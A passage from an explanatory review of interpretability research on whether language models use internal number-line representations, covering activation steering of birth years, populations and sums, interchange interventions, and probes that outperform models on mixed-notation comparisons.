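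Leaving out a whole range of numbers would be more informative than leaving out numbers at random. If a researcher fits an axis to three-digit numbers without the 700s, the 700s should still fall between the 600s and the 800s on a number line. A spelling code gives no reason to expect this. A digit circle would also pass this test, because it puts 7 between 6 and 8. But on a digit circle the 900s should be closer to the 100s than the 500s are, while on a number line the 900s should be the furthest from the 100s. Both comparisons need only the hidden states for the numbers from 100 to 999, which all have three digits.

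## Whether models use the ordering when they answer

Researchers can test whether a model uses its number line when it answers by moving a hidden state along the axis and checking whether the answer changes to match. Such edits can make a model give later birth years, larger populations or larger sums. But edits along unrelated axes often have similar effects, and the layers with the clearest number line aren't always where edits work best.

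### How an axis can be present but idle

Later parts of a model take information from a hidden state h by multiplying its values by weights and adding the products. Suppose one part picks up a number's size in this way, as r · h, where r is its list of weights. If a researcher adds α times a unit vector v to the hidden state, the result changes by

r · (h + αv) − r · h = α(r · v).

The effect of an edit along v depends on the angle between v and r, not on how well v orders the numbers. Suppose a hidden state has two values, both equal to the logarithm of the number, and the later layers use only the second. The first value orders the numbers perfectly, but an edit along it has no effect because r · v is 0. PC1 lies halfway between the two directions, so r · v is 0.71 and an edit along PC1 has 71% of the full effect. A linear probe could use either value, or any mixture of the two, with equal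 accuracy.

An edit may also change the answer even if the axis plays no part in normal processing. It may push the hidden state to a value that ordinary text never produces, and later layers may respond to that value. A successful edit therefore shows that the axis can influence the answer, but not that it normally does.

The size of the edit matters for the same reason. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested edits much larger than the natural changes in two models' hidden states, and compared them with other vectors of the same length. In a Qwen model, the vector built for the target task had an effect of 0.54 on the study's scale, compared with 0.18 for a random vector and 0.67 for a vector built for a different task. Outperforming a random direction is therefore a weak test, and a better control is a direction that encodes something unrelated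 to the question.

### Editing birth years and populations

Heinzerling and Inui introduced this test for numerical facts. For each property, they took 100 people or places that their PLS fit had not used. They added a multiple of one PLS component to Llama 2 13B's hidden state and recorded the number in its answer. They repeated this at 80 strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and scored each series by the rank correlation (rho) between edit strength and the number in the answer.

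Llama 2 13B correctly gives 1902 as the year of the philosopher Karl Popper's birth. These are some of its answers after edits along three of the components, with the strength scaled to run from −1 to 1:

| PLS component | −1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1815 | 1619 | 1902 | 1932 | 1941 | 0.91 |
| Fifth | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1957 | 2012 | 0.98 |
| Sixth | 1906 | 1901 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 | 0.39 |

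The first component covaries most with birth year, but shifting the hidden state along the fifth gave the most orderly answers, at least for this question.

Rho measures only whether the answers rise with the edit, so it can be high even when the answers are absurd. Editing along the first population component changed the stated population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, with a rho of 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui point out that the last two figures are roughly the populations of China and the world, and that such numbers are probably common in the training data. The size of the edits may also have contributed to these answers. Each edit stayed within the natural range of coordinates, but the researchers applied it at five neighbouring layers and to up to four tokens. The residual stream carries every edit forward, so the total shift could go well beyond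 that range.

The averages over 100 entities show how loosely the quality of the PLS fit is related to the effect of the edits:

| Property | R-squared of the PLS fit | Average rho between edit and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Among the first five properties, those with a better fit also had a more consistent effect. Elevation had by far the worst fit but the most consistent effect. Heinzerling and Inui take this consistency as a sign that the model represents elevation in an orderly way, but the poor fit makes that doubtful. The edit may instead work by pushing the answer towards larger numbers in general.

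Their test for side effects supports this suspicion. They moved hidden states along the direction for one property and asked the model about another, covering every combination of nine properties. In Llama 2 13B, moving hidden states along the population direction changed people's stated birth years more consistently (rho = 0.76) than towns' stated populations (0.65). The longitude direction had a stronger effect on area than on longitude.

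| Model | Average rho, intended property | Average rho, other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.57 |

These averages come from the full set of values Heinzerling and Inui published. Their text gives 0.85 for the intended properties in the 13B model, which doesn't match those values. They concluded that the larger model has more axes specific to one property, while the smaller one relies on a shared axis for small and large. With the corrected average, the two models hardly differ in this respect.

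Real correlations can explain some side effects, since someone born later probably also died later, but not all of them. Heinzerling and Inui note that higher places tend to have smaller populations, yet edits towards higher elevation raised the stated population (rho = 0.51). In both models, all 72 side effects were positive, as we would expect if the directions shared a component for larger numbers. Heinzerling and Inui don't specify whether each score comes from one PLS component or from the best of several, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

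So the edits change something that affects the numbers these models output, but it is less clear that this is a number line for birth years or for populations.

### From stating a birth year to comparing two

A model could use an axis to state when someone was born but not to work out which of two people is older. Heinzerling and Inui left open whether models use the axis for such comparisons. They later studied this with El-Shangiti and other colleagues, using questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" With the best of ten wordings, Llama-3-8B answered 76% of the birth questions correctly, 75% of similar questions about deaths and 56% of those about latitude. Guessing would give about 50%.

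The researchers left the first name alone and edited the hidden state at the last token of the second. If v is the first PLS component, the edit is

h ← h + α v / ‖v‖.

They then counted how often the answer changed. Answers about births and deaths changed more often than they did after an edit along a random direction. The difference was smaller for latitude, but this is hard to interpret because the model was already close to guessing. Edits to Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B also changed answers about births.

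The count includes every changed answer, sensible or not. Moving the second person's birth later should change answers only from no to yes, whereas an edit that merely disrupted the model would also change some from yes to no. Counting the two kinds of change separately would make the test much stronger, and so would using the death-year direction on birth questions as a control. El-Shangiti and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend heavily on α and that they didn't fully explore other values.

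In all three models, the edits had an effect only in roughly the first half of the layers. In Mistral, the effect peaked around layer 11 and disappeared around layer 16. The later layers may still use birth years. The model gives its answer at the end of the question, so attention has to copy the relevant information there from the second name, and after that, editing the name no longer changes the answer.

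### Sums and single digits

Zhu and colleagues found a similar change with depth when Mistral-7B added four-digit numbers. Before layer 14, replacing the hidden states at a number's digits strongly affected the sum, while replacing the hidden state at the prompt's last token had little effect. After layer 20, the reverse was true. A probe could also recover the first number from the hidden states at the words after it, but replacing those states had almost no effect. They describe such values as "memorized" rather than "used".

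One of their examples is even more relevant to number lines. The question was "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", and the replacement hidden states came from the same question with 9999 as the first number. These were the answers after replacements at layer 8:

| Digits with replaced hidden states | Answer | Sum it matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,912 | 5,678 + 1,234 |
| All four | 11,233 | 9,999 + 1,234 |
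| First | 10,912 | 9,678 + 1,234 |
| Second | 7,212 | 5,978 + 1,234 |
| Third | 6,932 | 5,698 + 1,234 |
| Fourth | 6,913 | 5,679 + 1,234 |

In the last row, the hidden state at the last digit is the one for 9,999, so it has that number's position on any size axis. If the model used that position to add, the sum should have risen by thousands. It rose by 1, so only the digit itself seems to have mattered. This agrees with Levy and Geva's experiments, in which edits to digit circles produced the intended number far more often than edits along a size direction.

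The example is only one question. Zhu and colleagues also report that replacing the last digit's hidden state in early layers usually had more effect than they expected, and they couldn't identify why. Addition also requires exact digits, so a model might use a number's size when comparing but not when adding.

The size of the answer appears to matter more than the size of the numbers being added. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a probe to predict the model's answer from the hidden state at the last token. They then pushed the model's hidden states along the probe's direction, towards larger numbers, while it wrote its answers to 1,000 problems. Pushing at layers 14 to 19 raised the answer in 73% of cases. That isn't overwhelming by itself, because random disruption might raise the answer about half the time. But pushing the other way lowered the answer with similar success,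 which random disruption wouldn't explain.

Pushing the hidden state along the axis gave only crude control over the answer. For 2,936 + 3,519, it changed the answer from 6,455 to 12,515. The same push produced gibberish in layers 0 to 5 and had no effect in layers 25 to 30. The researchers also tried to set the answer exactly, by moving the hidden state just far enough for the probe to predict a chosen number, but the model kept giving its original answer. An edit can therefore change the probe's prediction without changing the model's output. Zhu and colleagues suggest that adding a vector takes the hidden state out of the region the model normally uses. Alternatively, the edit may have been too small, or the model may get the answer mostly from other directions, as in the example with two copies of the logarithm.

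### Strong geometry where edits do little

The layers with the clearest number line aren't necessarily the ones where it can influence an answer. Cacioli tested this with questions such as whether three dozen is more than twenty-eight, which a model can't answer by comparing digits. Cacioli used a linear probe for the logarithm of size to find a direction in the hidden states. For each of 200 questions, Cacioli moved the hidden states along this direction at four strengths, measured the change in the probability of the answer, and compared it with the effect of ten random directions.

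| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Ratio to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 23 | 0.011 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.3 |

(The paper also gives 0.001 for Llama's layer 23 in one place, but 0.011 fits its value for random directions.) Distances between hidden states best matched the logarithm of size in layers 23 and 22. Cacioli concludes that the number line affects comparisons in early layers but not in the later ones, where it is clearest.

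The Llama results fit this conclusion better than the Mistral results. In Mistral, random directions also lost most of their effect by layer 22, so the size direction kept much of its advantage over them. The largest effect was only 2.8 percentage points, in a model that answered 79% of the questions correctly. The test was also exploratory. Cacioli had planned to use pairs of written numbers, but the models already got 98% and 99% of those right, which left little room for an edit to change anything.

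Cacioli also acknowledges that, with only 26 numbers to fit, many directions would have suited the probe equally well, and the study tested only one. That direction did roughly agree with PC1, which had a correlation above 0.80 with the logarithm of size. Cacioli adds that the later layers might use size in a way that moving along one straight line doesn't affect.

The result may also depend on which token was edited, which the paper doesn't specify. If the edits were made at the numbers, we would expect little effect at layers 22 and 23, for the same reason that El-Shangiti and colleagues' edits stopped working halfway through the model. Repeating the test at the last token of the question would show whether the later layers don't use the axis or whether the information had already moved to later tokens.

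### What the errors suggest

A model's mistakes are indirect evidence of whether it uses a number line. If it compares numbers by their positions on a logarithmic axis with constant noise, its accuracy should depend on their ratio. On the same kind of question, Cacioli found that Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when one quantity was 5% larger than the other to 89% when it was three times as large. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy also depended on the ratio, but Mistral's depended more on the difference. Cacioli estimates that two quantities must differ by about 20% for Llama to compare them reliably, which is within the human range, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 36%.

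The increase in Llama's accuracy is too small to come from a noisy number line alone. If the noise were constant on a logarithmic axis, a model that was right 75% of the time when two quantities differed by 5% would be right more than 99% of the time when they differed by 20%. Llama was still wrong 11% of the time when one quantity was three times the other. Most of those errors must have another cause, such as difficulty with the wording or a preference for one of the two answer options.

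The base version of Llama-3-8B, which Meta hadn't trained to follow instructions, had just as clear a number line but scored 50% on these questions. Further training improved the answers without making the number line clearer. The improvement may have come more from learning to follow instructions than from handling numbers better, since the base model didn't respond properly to the question format.

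### Directions chosen for their effect

PCA, PLS and linear probes choose a direction without checking whether it affects the answer. Distributed alignment search chooses it for that effect. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, takes the coordinate along a unit vector u from the second hidden state h′ and puts it into the first:

h ← h + ((h′ − h) · u)u.

Training adjusts u to maximize how often the model gives the answer that matches the exchanged value. This rate is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Each new coordinate comes from a real hidden state, so the edits stay closer to the natural range than adding an arbitrary multiple of u does. But because training chooses u for its effect on the answers, the result needs testing on new prompts, just as PLS needs testing on new numbers.

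*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) used this method on a task where a model compares two numbers. The hidden states formed a curve on the first three principal components, but the search found a single direction at layer 13 that tracked the first number's value and affected the answer. At layer 15, a single direction for the result of the comparison controlled the model's choice. The numbers can lie on a curve while the model uses something close to a straight axis through it. This is more direct evidence that the model uses the ordering than the PLS experiments provide, because the exchanged coordinate tracks a number's value and has a specific effect on the comparison.

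With units, one axis for overall size doesn't describe the process as well. To compare 3 kilometres with 500 metres, a model could work out both lengths and compare them. It could also add two separate differences:

log(3/500) + log(1,000/1) = −2.2 + 3 = 0.8.

The first term compares the numbers and the second compares the units. Since the total is positive, 3 kilometres is longer. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) searched Qwen3-4B's hidden states for directions matching each method. At every layer tested, exchanging the two separate differences changed the answers as predicted more often than exchanging overall lengths did. Exchanging overall lengths still did better than chance, so the model seems to represent overall length to some extent. This may help explain why the models in Cacioli's study compared durations and lengths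 so badly, since those questions also mixed units.

A model that writes a number digit by digit has to keep track of the digits it hasn't written yet. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) edited 22 dimensions of the hidden state, which made the model write the intended number in about 80% of cases. It then divided the edit into a part that directly affects the next digit and a part that doesn't. When only the second part came from a different number, the next digit stayed the same but the later digits changed to match that number. So the model uses information about the number beyond its next digit. This doesn't show whether the 22 dimensions include an axis that orders numbers by size, because a code for the remaining digits could have the same effect.

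### When a probe answers better than the model

A model can also fail to use numerical information that its hidden states contain. Yuchi and colleagues asked models which of two numbers was larger when only one was in scientific notation, as with 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models got every comparison right when both numbers used the same notation, but averaged only 57% accuracy when the notation was mixed. A linear probe trained on the hidden state at the end of the question reached 96%.

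| Model | Model's own answers | Probe | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
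| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 57.3% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

The first two columns aren't a fair comparison, because the probe learned from 8,000 labelled questions while each model saw one worked example. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, because the correct answer came second in the example. When Yuchi and colleagues reversed the example, Llama-2 chose the first number every time. All the models did better with more examples. After they were fine-tuned on the 8,000 questions, their average accuracy was within five points of the probe's. Much of the original gap therefore came from the models not having learned how to do the task.

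The probe could also have made the comparison itself. If the hidden state contains the logarithms of both numbers, a linear probe can subtract one from the other, even if the model never does. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against this. They trained other probes to predict each number's size and compared the predictions. When the numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the predictions was no better than guessing, but the probe trained to pick the larger number did much better in four of the seven models. They suggest that those four models had made the comparison internally.

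To test whether better hidden states lead to better answers, the researchers fine-tuned each model again with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + 0.02 × probe loss.

The probe loss is small when a linear probe, placed 90% of the way through the model, correctly predicts which number is larger. Adding this loss to ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%. The abstract wrongly describes this 3.2-point gain as an improvement over the base models. Six models improved by 0.1 to 11 points, and Llama-3.1 got slightly worse.

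This is evidence that making the result of the comparison easier to read from the hidden states can improve the answers, but not that a clearer number line does. Yuchi and colleagues also tried a loss term that rewarded accurate predictions of each number's size, which comes closer to training a number line. It didn't help, and they suspect the predictions were already so accurate that there was little to gain.

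They also found that models with better probes in their first three layers tended to give more correct answers before fine-tuning. Like Awad and colleagues' link between spacing and accuracy, this is a correlation across a few models that differ in many other ways. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't edit hidden states while the models were answering. One could move the original models' hidden state at the end of the question along the probe's direction and see whether the answer switches to the other number. If it switched in Qwen3 but not in Mistral, that would suggest that Mistral encodes the result but doesn't use it.
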